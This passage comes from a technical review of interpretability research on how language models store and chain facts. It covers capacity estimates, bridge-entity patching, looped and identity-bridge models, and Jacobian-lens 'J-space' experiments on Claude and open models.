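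| No two-step question uses "Alice's boss" as the second step | No | No | Yes |

### Counting what a model has stored

Johnston and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people and gave each one 17 relations and four properties, such as a birth city. The relations had no structure, so a person's "child" might not have that person as a "parent". The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters and usually four layers. They saw every fact as a one-step question, and they saw two-step questions ten times as often. Training continued until the loss had almost stopped falling, which typically took about 160 billion tokens.

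To estimate a model's content under each theory, the researchers took the bits that perfect answers would require and subtracted the bits that the model's errors showed it lacked. A 170,000-parameter model that answers everything correctly in the 1,000-person example would hold about 17 bits per parameter if it had memorised every answer separately, far above the supposed limit. It would hold 2 bits per parameter with two lookups and 1 with one reused lookup. The 1-bit result is within the limit and implies only that the model uses half its capacity, so choosing between one copy and two requires knowing that capacity to within a factor of two.

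On one-step questions, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter rather than 2. On two-step questions, the two-lookup estimate came close to 2 bits per parameter before levelling off as the models ran out of facts to learn. Neither of the other theories fitted nearly as well. But if 1.6 bits is the real limit under this training setup, an estimate close to 2 is too high, and the models may have stored somewhat less than two full copies. The estimates are too rough to settle this, especially since the curves bent in ways the researchers couldn't fully explain.

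The generalisation results don't depend on the capacity figure, and they matched the two-lookup theory exactly. Models could answer a new question if they had practised both of its steps in other two-step questions. They failed whenever the two-step training questions systematically left out part of either step.

When the models wrote out the intermediate person before answering, they learned more facts than they could have stored twice, and came close to the limit for storing each fact once. This makes sense because "Alice" becomes an input token once the model has written it, so the same early layers can look up her boss. The generalisation results matched this less closely here. The models always failed on people whom the researchers had excluded from the first step, always succeeded on facts excluded from the second step, and had mixed results on the other tests.

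Cutting the number of relations from 17 to four could also push small models into memorising every answer separately. With fewer relations there are fewer two-step questions, so each one comes up more often. When the training data had ten two-step questions for every one-step question, a particular two-step question appeared 10/4 = 2.5 times as often as a particular one-step question with four relations, but only 10/17, or about 0.6, times as often with 17. With four relations, the models hardly learned the one-step facts, answered no held-out questions, and had about the content that the separate-memory theory predicts. Johnston and colleagues think these models filled up with individual answers early in training. To learn the one-step facts, they would have had to give up some of those answers, which would have raised the loss before it could fall.

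If a model uses two lookups, it should represent Alice's identity somewhere between them. But linear probes recovered the intermediate person no better from models that generalised than from models that memorised, and barely better than they recovered an arbitrary other relation of Bob's. The first lookup might encode Alice nonlinearly, in a form that the second lookup could read but a linear probe would miss.

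### How reliable is the capacity figure?

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing the capacity figure and the theory of composition together. Estimates of capacity vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing each fact twice also doubles the capacity needed, so undertraining could be mistaken for a second copy, although this is unlikely for models that trained until they stopped improving.

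Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer models that could memorise sets of random facts perfectly. Counting every parameter, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on sets of 1,560 facts or more, and 0.72 to 1.80 on smaller sets. This supports a limit of around 2 bits per parameter. But every person or thing in the data had its own token, and for the largest set, 99% of the parameters were in the table of token vectors. Dividing that set's roughly 700,000 bits by the 4,617 parameters outside the table gives about 150 bits per parameter.

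An average over the whole model is therefore weak evidence of how much its later layers can hold, which is what the two-lookup theory is about. This is less of a problem for Johnston and colleagues' models, which used a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens for up to 250,000 people, so most people couldn't have their own token vector.

Basareh and colleagues also tried data in which a third of the facts followed from pairs of the others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, models could memorise this data at a smaller size than they needed for random data. These models had only one layer, so they could not keep another copy of a fact in a later one. The difference in size appeared only after the researchers tuned many training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the structured data needed models as large as the random data did.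 The size a model needs can therefore depend on how well it is trained as well as on the procedure it uses.

### Moving the bridge entity between questions

If the two-lookup theory is right, later layers should lack any fact that the model has never practised as a second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for this gap inside an eight-layer model. Their data had 2,000 entities and 40,000 one-step facts. The model saw all of these facts, but the two-step training questions used only 95% of them. That produced four kinds of test question:

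| Test | First-step fact | Second-step fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised in two-step questions | Practised in two-step questions | Perfect after long training |
| OI | Seen only on its own | Practised in two-step questions | Improved later in training |
| IO | Practised in two-step questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| OO | Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

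The improvement on OI conflicts with Johnston and colleagues' results, where excluding a fact from the first step made the model fail. The format of the questions may explain the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a one-step fact reads "Bob mother Alice" and a two-step question starts "Bob mother boss". The model's state at "mother" depends only on the text up to that word, so it is identical in both, and learning the one-step fact also trains the first lookup. In Johnston and colleagues' English questions, the model gives a one-step answer after the question mark. It could learn to look up the mother there, which wouldn't help when another relation follows.

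The logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly at the first relation by layer 5. To find out whether the model represents Alice the same way wherever she comes from, the researchers patched that state between questions:

1. Take a two-step question that passes through Alice, such as "Bob mother boss".
2. Run a one-step fact that also leads to Alice, such as "Carol sister", and save the layer 5 state at "sister".
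3. Put that state in place of the layer 5 state at "mother".
4. Check whether the model still names Alice's boss.

This patch keeps the bridge entity the same and changes only its source, whereas the patch in Claude swaps in a different entity to see whether the answer changes. Early in training, this patch usually made the answer wrong. When the saved state came from a practised fact, the patch's success rate then rose along with accuracy on II; when it came from a fact seen only on its own, the rise came later, along with accuracy on OI. Replacing the state with noise ruined performance, so the model was using that position. The timing suggests that a common representation of Alice allows the model to handle new first steps, but this correlation doesn't prove it.

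To explain the failures on IO and OO, Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers learn to do very little with one-step facts. By layer 5, the model has computed the answer to a one-step question, and the remaining layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer was almost exact on one-step questions but worse on two-step ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a two-step question attention still has to bring Alice from another position after layer 5, which would make a linear map fit badly whatever facts the upper layers contained.

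A retraining experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained the later layers on facts that had appeared only on their own in the original training, using internal states for "Alice" and "boss" as inputs instead of tokens. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially, although the retraining included no new two-step questions. Training the later layers on a fact that the earlier layers already stored was enough to make it usable as a second step, as the two-lookup theory predicts.

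### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that later layers lack the facts, giving them the same weights as the earlier layers should also fix it. Zhang and colleagues trained a *looped* model, in which the top four layers share the weights of the bottom four. These are its accuracies, including those for a newer Llama-style architecture and for natural-language questions built from Wikidata:

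| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. The cosine similarity between the layer 5 state for "Bob mother" and the layer 1 state for the token "Alice" was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. The second pass could therefore process the result of the first pass much like an ordinary input.

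*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that models with repeated layers can combine stored facts where ordinary transformers struggle, and that extra passes allow longer chains, up to a point. But sharing layers doesn't fully solve the problem. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped model learned its training data perfectly and still made many mistakes on new combinations. It had found the bridge entity before the second pass, and the shared layers could recall every one-step fact, so missing copies of facts can't explain those mistakes. The 54% in the table above supports the same conclusion. Even if the facts are in the right place, the output of one lookup has to be in a form the next lookup can use.

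### The identity bridge

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) addressed that mismatch without sharing any layers. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to treat "Alice" the same way as an answer and as an input, so they added examples, called an *identity bridge*, in which "Alice" is both the input and the correct output. The rest of the training data contained only one-step facts.

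Without the extra examples, the models failed on two-step questions, and a state copied from "Bob mother" didn't work as a replacement for "Alice" in "Alice boss". With the extra examples, several architectures answered almost every question correctly in the simplest setting, which had only one possible first relation.

This looks like a serious problem for the two-lookup theory, since the models had never practised any fact as part of a two-step question. But a much simpler model, which has no separate lookup stages at all, could do the task too. It gives each token a row of scores for the possible answers and adds the rows together. Suppose the rows look like this for "Bob mother boss", where Dan is Alice's boss:

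| Token | Alice | Other mothers | Dan | Other bosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mother | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| boss | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The model answers Dan because Bob's row gives him a slightly higher score than the other bosses, and it never has to look up Alice. Lin and colleagues prove that the identity bridge produces this difference in the simplest setting, given enough entities and standard assumptions about training. Alice's row has to give high scores to Alice, because of the identity examples, and to Dan, because he is her boss. Bob's row also has to give Alice a high score. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which rows share structure, so some of Dan's high score in Alice's row carries over to Bob's. Without the identity examples, Bob's row gives all the bosses the same score.

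Such a shortcut can't work in general. Suppose Dan is the boss of Bob's mother and Carol's father, and Eve is the boss of Bob's father and Carol's mother. To get the two questions whose answer is Dan right, the rows for Bob, Carol, "mother" and "father" together have to favour Dan over Eve. To get the two questions whose answer is Eve right, the same four rows have to favour Eve over Dan. In the experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from 1 to 9. The decline was similar for GPT-2-style models and the simple additive model, so the transformers may have been using much the same shortcut.

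Starting training from smaller weights, or penalising large weights more heavily, restored much of the accuracy. In those models, the internal state for "Bob mother" moved towards the state for "Alice", which looks more like a real intermediate step.

Lin and colleagues' success weakens one argument for two copies but doesn't refute the storage estimate. In their data, the mothers never appear as the starting person in a question, and the first and second relations come from separate sets, so a model can keep all the "mother" facts in early layers and all the "boss" facts in later ones, with only one copy of each. In Johnston and colleagues' data, the same 17 relations can appear in either step. But the identity bridge does show that failing on a new combination doesn't prove a fact is missing from the later layers, because the model may have both facts in the right place and be unable to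 connect them. Measuring the capacity of models with an identity bridge, using relations that can appear in either step, would separate these explanations, but neither group has reported doing so.

### Signs of shortcuts in pretrained models

Pretrained models can already copy a word from input to output, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this ability gives the models something like an identity bridge. To look for the shortcut, they fine-tuned pretrained models on one-step facts and then tested them on prompts that left out the middle of the question, such as "the novel was born in the city of". When fine-tuning had taught a model to answer the full question about the novel's author, it usually also made the author's birthplace more likely after the incomplete prompt. That fits a direct link from novel to city, but a model could also treat the prompt as if it were about the author and then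 look up the birthplace in the normal way.

Information also sometimes appears in a different order than the two-lookup theory predicts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that information about later steps can appear at the last token in surprisingly early layers. This early signal had some effect on the answer, particularly in weaker models and on longer chains. A model may combine a quick association with a slower lookup, which could make the boss decodable before the mother.

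Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorised the combined answers. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This result is consistent with the models storing two copies of the real fact, since it may have appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including as a second step. It is equally consistent with their storing one copy in a more widely usable form.

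### Two steps when the facts are in the prompt

If missing copies were the only obstacle, models should find two-step questions easy when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt lists the birth years of three people, followed by three more people who each share a birth year with someone in the first group. For example, given that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model must give Bob's birth year.

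Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Every model stayed within five percentage points of that, except the 8B transformers, which reached about 50%. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5). Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. When the prompt stated a person's year directly, without added text, all the models tested recalled it at least 99% of the time. The models could do each lookup, and they didn't need to store anything about Ann or Bob, so the difficulty was chaining the lookups.

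Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found a similar difficulty in small transformers that they trained on chained lookups. Their aim was to compare seven formal theories of what transformers can compute. Each lookup is the kind that an induction head performs. In the sequence "b d a b c a", the first lookup starts from the final "a", finds the earlier "a", and returns the token after it, "b". The second starts from that "b", finds the earlier "b", and returns the token after it, "d".

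Most of the theories replace a transformer with a simpler mathematical object and ask what that object can do. The table gives each theory's prediction for two chained lookups, and the number of tasks in the full set on which it correctly predicted whether a small transformer would learn:

| Theory | What it models | Two lookups | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention that picks exactly one earlier token | Easy | 15 of 19 |
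| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Easy | 12 of 19 |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | Easy | 10 of 19 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count the earlier tokens meeting a condition | Hard | 16 of 19 |
| MPC | Many machines exchanging limited messages in a few rounds | Easy | 10 of 19 |
| BAPO | Limited information passing from earlier text to later text | Easy | 12 of 19 |
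| Sensitivity | How often changing one input bit changes the answer | No prediction | 6 of 9 |

Four-layer transformers learned a single lookup at every length tested, up to 256. They learned two lookups only at length 8, and never learned three. In a separate test, models trained on lengths up to 32 could still do a single lookup at length 256 in only 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.

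C-RASP correctly predicted that two and three lookups are hard, but for the wrong reason. It has no way to choose a token by its content, so it also predicts, incorrectly, that a single lookup is hard. The five theories that predicted "easy" address whether some setting of the weights could do the task, or whether the task fits within a limit on circuits or communication, but not whether training will find those weights. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a good theory has to explain learning as well as what the architecture can express. Their models were small and had at most 65,536 training examples, so more training might have changed the results for two lookups.

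Much larger models can chain lookups without writing out the intermediate steps. The online post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning. When the prompt supplied a table for each lookup and repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly.

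Gemini scored only 46% on two-step questions without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. The filler contains no useful information, and it doesn't give the model a longer chain of layers, because a token's early layers can't use the output of an earlier token's late layers. It only allows more work in parallel, so the model already had enough layers for at least some of the questions it failed without filler. Csordás and colleagues found that models didn't use more of their depth on factual questions with more steps, which is easier to understand if depth often isn't what limits the answer.

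## Two routes for the same information in Claude

Large models can answer some two-step questions without writing out the steps. If they do take two steps, the result of the first must exist somewhere inside the network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such results in Anthropic's Claude models. They found internal directions that each correspond to a word, and they could often change an answer by exchanging one word's direction for another's. In some tasks the exchange had no effect, even though the model was clearly using the information. Claude seems to have at least two routes for some facts, and the task determines which one matters.

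### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we change an activation very slightly. Which words does the model become more likely to produce, now or later in the text? The *Jacobian* is a matrix that answers the first part of this question. Each entry shows how much one number in the final layer's vector changes per small change in one number at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and took the average:

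$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{passages},\; s \le u}\; \frac{\partial h_L(u)}{\partial h_\ell(s)}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $s$ is the position of the change, and $u$ is the same position or a later one. The *Jacobian lens* multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's own final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

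The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. Averaging over many passages is supposed to identify which tokens an activation generally makes the model likely to output, regardless of its effect in any one passage.

The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens is fitted to the model's final predictions, so it can mislead when two quantities occur together. Suppose a layer contains numbers $a$ and $b$ that are equal in every training text, and the output equals $b$. A regression can predict the output perfectly by giving each number half the weight, but the output's derivative is 0 with respect to $a$ and 1 with respect to $b$.

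Because the lens averages derivatives, it can also miss information whose effect depends on the context. If the output is $xy$, and $y$ is 1 in half the texts and −1 in the other half, then $x$ affects the output in every text, but the average derivative of the output with respect to $x$ is zero.

On one question, the hidden middle step was Mars and the answer was red. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" without first showing "color" or "Mars", and the logit lens showed only fragments of words before layer 58. The study numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth, and samples 25 of them. The Jacobian lens recovered known middle steps most often on all six sets of prompts, although its lead over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest.

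*J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, shows the same difference in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24.

The lens output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers and becomes readable at about layer 38. To check whether this boundary exists in the model or only in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and measured the activations directly. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model therefore seems to start processing the input differently at about that depth.

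### Word-linked directions and how to swap them

At each layer, the lens gives every token a direction, which is the token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation can be written as a combination of these directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define *J-space* as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most $k$ of these directions, with no negative weights.

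For example, if the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and $k = 1$, the J-space contains the activation $(2, 0)$ but not $(1, 1)$. With $k = 2$, it contains both. How much of an activation counts as J-space therefore depends on $k$, and the researchers call their choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary. They usually set it to 25 or less, because adding more directions in the middle layers typically improved the fit no more than adding random ones. With this limit, the J-space explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained.

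To swap two concepts, the researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix $V$, calculate how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which corrects for overlap between the directions, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If "spider" is $(1, 0, 0)$, "ant" is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the activation is $(5, 1, 7)$, the swap produces $(1, 5, 7)$. Nobody trained these directions to change a particular answer, so the swap is less likely than a trained patch to work by exploiting an unused direction, though it still could.

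### Changing the middle step

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention spiders, but the lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, with random replacements from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

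Swapping the middle step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6". We would expect this if the model first identifies the spider and then works out the number of legs. Alternatively, the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", and "ant" some of "6", so that the swap changes the answer without any second step. But then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

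The timing is also evidence against the kind of additive shortcut that Lin and colleagues found, in which clues add up to an answer without an intermediate lookup. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, "champagne" could activate a general direction for French things, which combines with "capital" to give Paris. An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to write a public review of the study thinks this explanation is unlikely, because if it were right, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In the reviewer's tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

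Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether the rest of the activation could do the same job. For each hidden concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. These are the results of swapping each part on 90 questions:

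| What the researchers swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged activation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Holding the J-space values fixed stops later layers from translating the remainder back into the J-space. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects the answer mostly through this translation. But the 6% may understate the remainder's direct effect, because the control also keeps the original concept in the J-space. A model that receives "China" in one form and "France" in another could give the original answer even if it can use both.

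Hidden concepts can also affect words that come before the one they name. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The directions also work across languages. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "long" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

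### Intermediate results in arithmetic

The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. All three numbers rose in the lens's rankings in the middle layers. 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers sampled 25 layers, so the eight-layer gap spans only about two measurements.

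A second method, which doesn't use the lens, gave the same order. The researchers averaged activations over problems in which an intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 this way altered the answer only around layer 71. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

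Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed what the model did with each value:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 4 or 17 → another number | Depends on the number | Almost none |
| 7 → another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but not the top answer |

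Swapping in 63 led to different answers depending on which result it replaced, so the model does more than copy the swapped-in number to the output. This is strong evidence that the model solves this problem step by step. But the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, since only its result, 21, responds to a swap. Most of the traced influence on the answer also passed through activity outside the J-space.

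Csordás and colleagues saw no such order when they removed information at the positions of the input numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. All the numbers in a problem mattered until about the middle of the network. But a model could read all the inputs by the middle layers and still compute the results one after another at the final position.

### Where the two routes separate

To compare routes, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages without naming the language, and followed each with tasks that depended on it. They then swapped the language's direction for another's at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

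| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it has one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

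Across the eight passages, swaps changed the answers to the first four kinds of question nearly every time but left the last two tasks largely unaffected. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, including the continuation, where the model didn't need it.

The model may take the language of its continuation directly from the words of the passage, which the swap did not change. Those words were also available when the model had to name the language, but it followed the swapped direction instead. The two tasks therefore rely on different sources for the same fact.

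Another experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue one, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line and break it at the right point. Claude did this well, but the lens showed no numbers during the task. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and Claude answered 46. Numbers appeared at even more positions when the researchers asked for the first letter of that number, which requires another step.

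Swapping the forties for the sixties at every position changed the answer from 46 to 65 and the letter from F to S, but didn't change where Claude broke the line. The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap changes little if the number directions are barely active. More importantly, Claude can use the length of a line without representing it as a number word, and produces that word when a question requires it.

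Probes give the clearest evidence that Claude has two representations of the same information, one that follows the text and one that follows instructions. The researchers trained probes for properties such as programming language and verb tense, then removed the J-space part of each probe. When they told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, the lens ranked "python" much higher, but the probe's reading hardly changed. Real past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

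The same direction can also have different roles at different depths. One set of prompts implied a concept, such as France, and asked Claude either to name it or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction at layers 38–54 hardly affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made Claude fail about five times as often when asked to avoid it. Removing the direction at layers 75–92 made Claude less likely to say the concept in both tasks. The direction seems to help Claude avoid the concept at the earlier layers and say it at the later ones.

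### One direction, many questions

If every question about France relies on the same direction, one swap should change all the answers. When researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, argues that Claude can't be storing a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, because the swap would then have affected at most one copy. That doesn't quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every position and in a range of layers, and so could have changed several copies that share a direction.

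The full test had 16 kinds of question and 192 swaps. The replacement's answer came first in 76 of them, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the results varied widely:

| What the question was about | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Numbers | 0 of 48 |

Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was only weakly active before the swap. For numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute outside the J-space or represent small numbers along directions that don't match the lens's. The results support a shared representation for countries but don't yet establish a general rule.

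Some mismatches are inevitable because the lens has directions only for single tokens. It shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change a composer's nationality. When the researchers instead built a direction for each full name from passages that lead up to it, swapping those directions changed "Russian" to "German". Even when every concept has its own token, the lens gives only a list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and doesn't show how the concepts are related.

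None of these swaps shows whether Claude stores the facts about France once or twice, because a shared direction could be the input to one set of facts or to separate copies in different layers.

### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across layer ranges of different sizes. They kept the directions for tokens the model was already likely to say next, to avoid directly deleting its answer. With the largest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

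On a wider set of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but its scores for translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its scores on school maths problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The researchers describe this as a split between automatic and flexible tasks, but it could partly reflect the format of the tests. Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing an option or copying from a text, and most of those it failed require producing something new. Song and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed whole layers from other models. Scores on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, also fell sharply, although the researchers elsewhere count recalling a single fact as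 automatic. They acknowledge they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Connections in the weights

If many parts of the network use the J-space, the weights should respond unusually strongly to its directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-space direction as to a random one. It responded about as strongly to directions that individual neurons write to as to random ones. The researchers also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-space directions and neuron directions from the neighbouring layer. The closest match was a J-space direction for 60–65% of neurons in the middle layers and about 15% in earlier ones.

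Some of this follows from how the lens works, because it selects directions in which small changes have a large average effect on the final layer. A strong response from the next MLP is one way to produce such an effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network.

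The average may also depend heavily on a small share of the routes. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the largest Jacobians are concentrated over short distances and at a few positions. The paper proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs of positions and treating the rest as noise.

Removing attention heads gives less circular evidence. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to find the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy J-space directions most strongly and faithfully, then switched them off. In the layers where this mattered most, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed on the list, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. They also added a word's direction while the model was reading and asked it to identify the added concept. Removing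 the selected heads cut its success rate from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did no harm. The selected heads therefore seem to carry J-space information between positions, and ordinary text prediction mostly doesn't depend on them.

### Tests by other researchers

The invited reviewer found the swaps in multi-step problems the most convincing evidence that Claude stores intermediate results in a form that later steps can use. The reviewer treats the lens as an approximation that is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Errors in a direction matter more when an experimenter changes an activation than when they only read it, because the swap also adds those errors to the network.

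The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from 25 passages. They also saw Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appear after ambiguous text, such as the first line of a verse, shortly before "song" or "poem". Suppressing the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. This early result suggests that a model may represent which operation it is carrying out as well as the information it is using.

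Another independent project reported reproducing five of six main findings on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's interactive online tool, *jacobian lens*, shows "spiders" as the top entry when Qwen answers the question about legs. The tool now covers ten more open models. At least one replication attempt failed, according to the title of the online post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and don't know how the J-space changes with model size.

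In November 2026, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested whether the lens can predict where a probe will work. They studied two open models that reasoned in writing about how to move through a grid. At each token, they measured how much probability the lens gave to words about direction, which they call *loudness*. They also cut the reasoning off at that token and made the model choose a move, and trained probes to predict the choice. These are the accuracies of linear probes trained on randomly chosen tokens, where guessing would score 25%:

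| Tokens tested | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest by the Jacobian lens | 75.1% | 43.2% |
| Loudest by the logit lens | 69.8% | 42.1% |
| Random | 65.5% | 34.7% |

The link between loudness and accuracy remained after the researchers excluded direction words and the tokens next to them, so the probes were doing more than reading "left" from the text. Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict how well the probes could read the move. The evidence comes from one type of task, and choosing the loudest layer did not clearly improve on choosing a middle one.

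The lens alone could not identify the move. When Dimofte and colleagues used its highest-ranked direction as the prediction, they were right 26.6% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen. A model may represent several candidate moves at once, which would make direction words prominent without ranking the chosen one first. The choice could also lie mostly outside the J-space, in activity that a trained probe can read but the lens's word list doesn't capture.

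## Predicting the stored information before looking: belief states in small transformers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a quantity that people find meaningful, such as a quotient, a bridge entity or the word "spider", and then looked for it in the activations. When they train a network on artificial data and know exactly what process generated it, they can instead calculate what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and even what geometric shape that information should have, before they look inside the network.

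### Hidden states and beliefs

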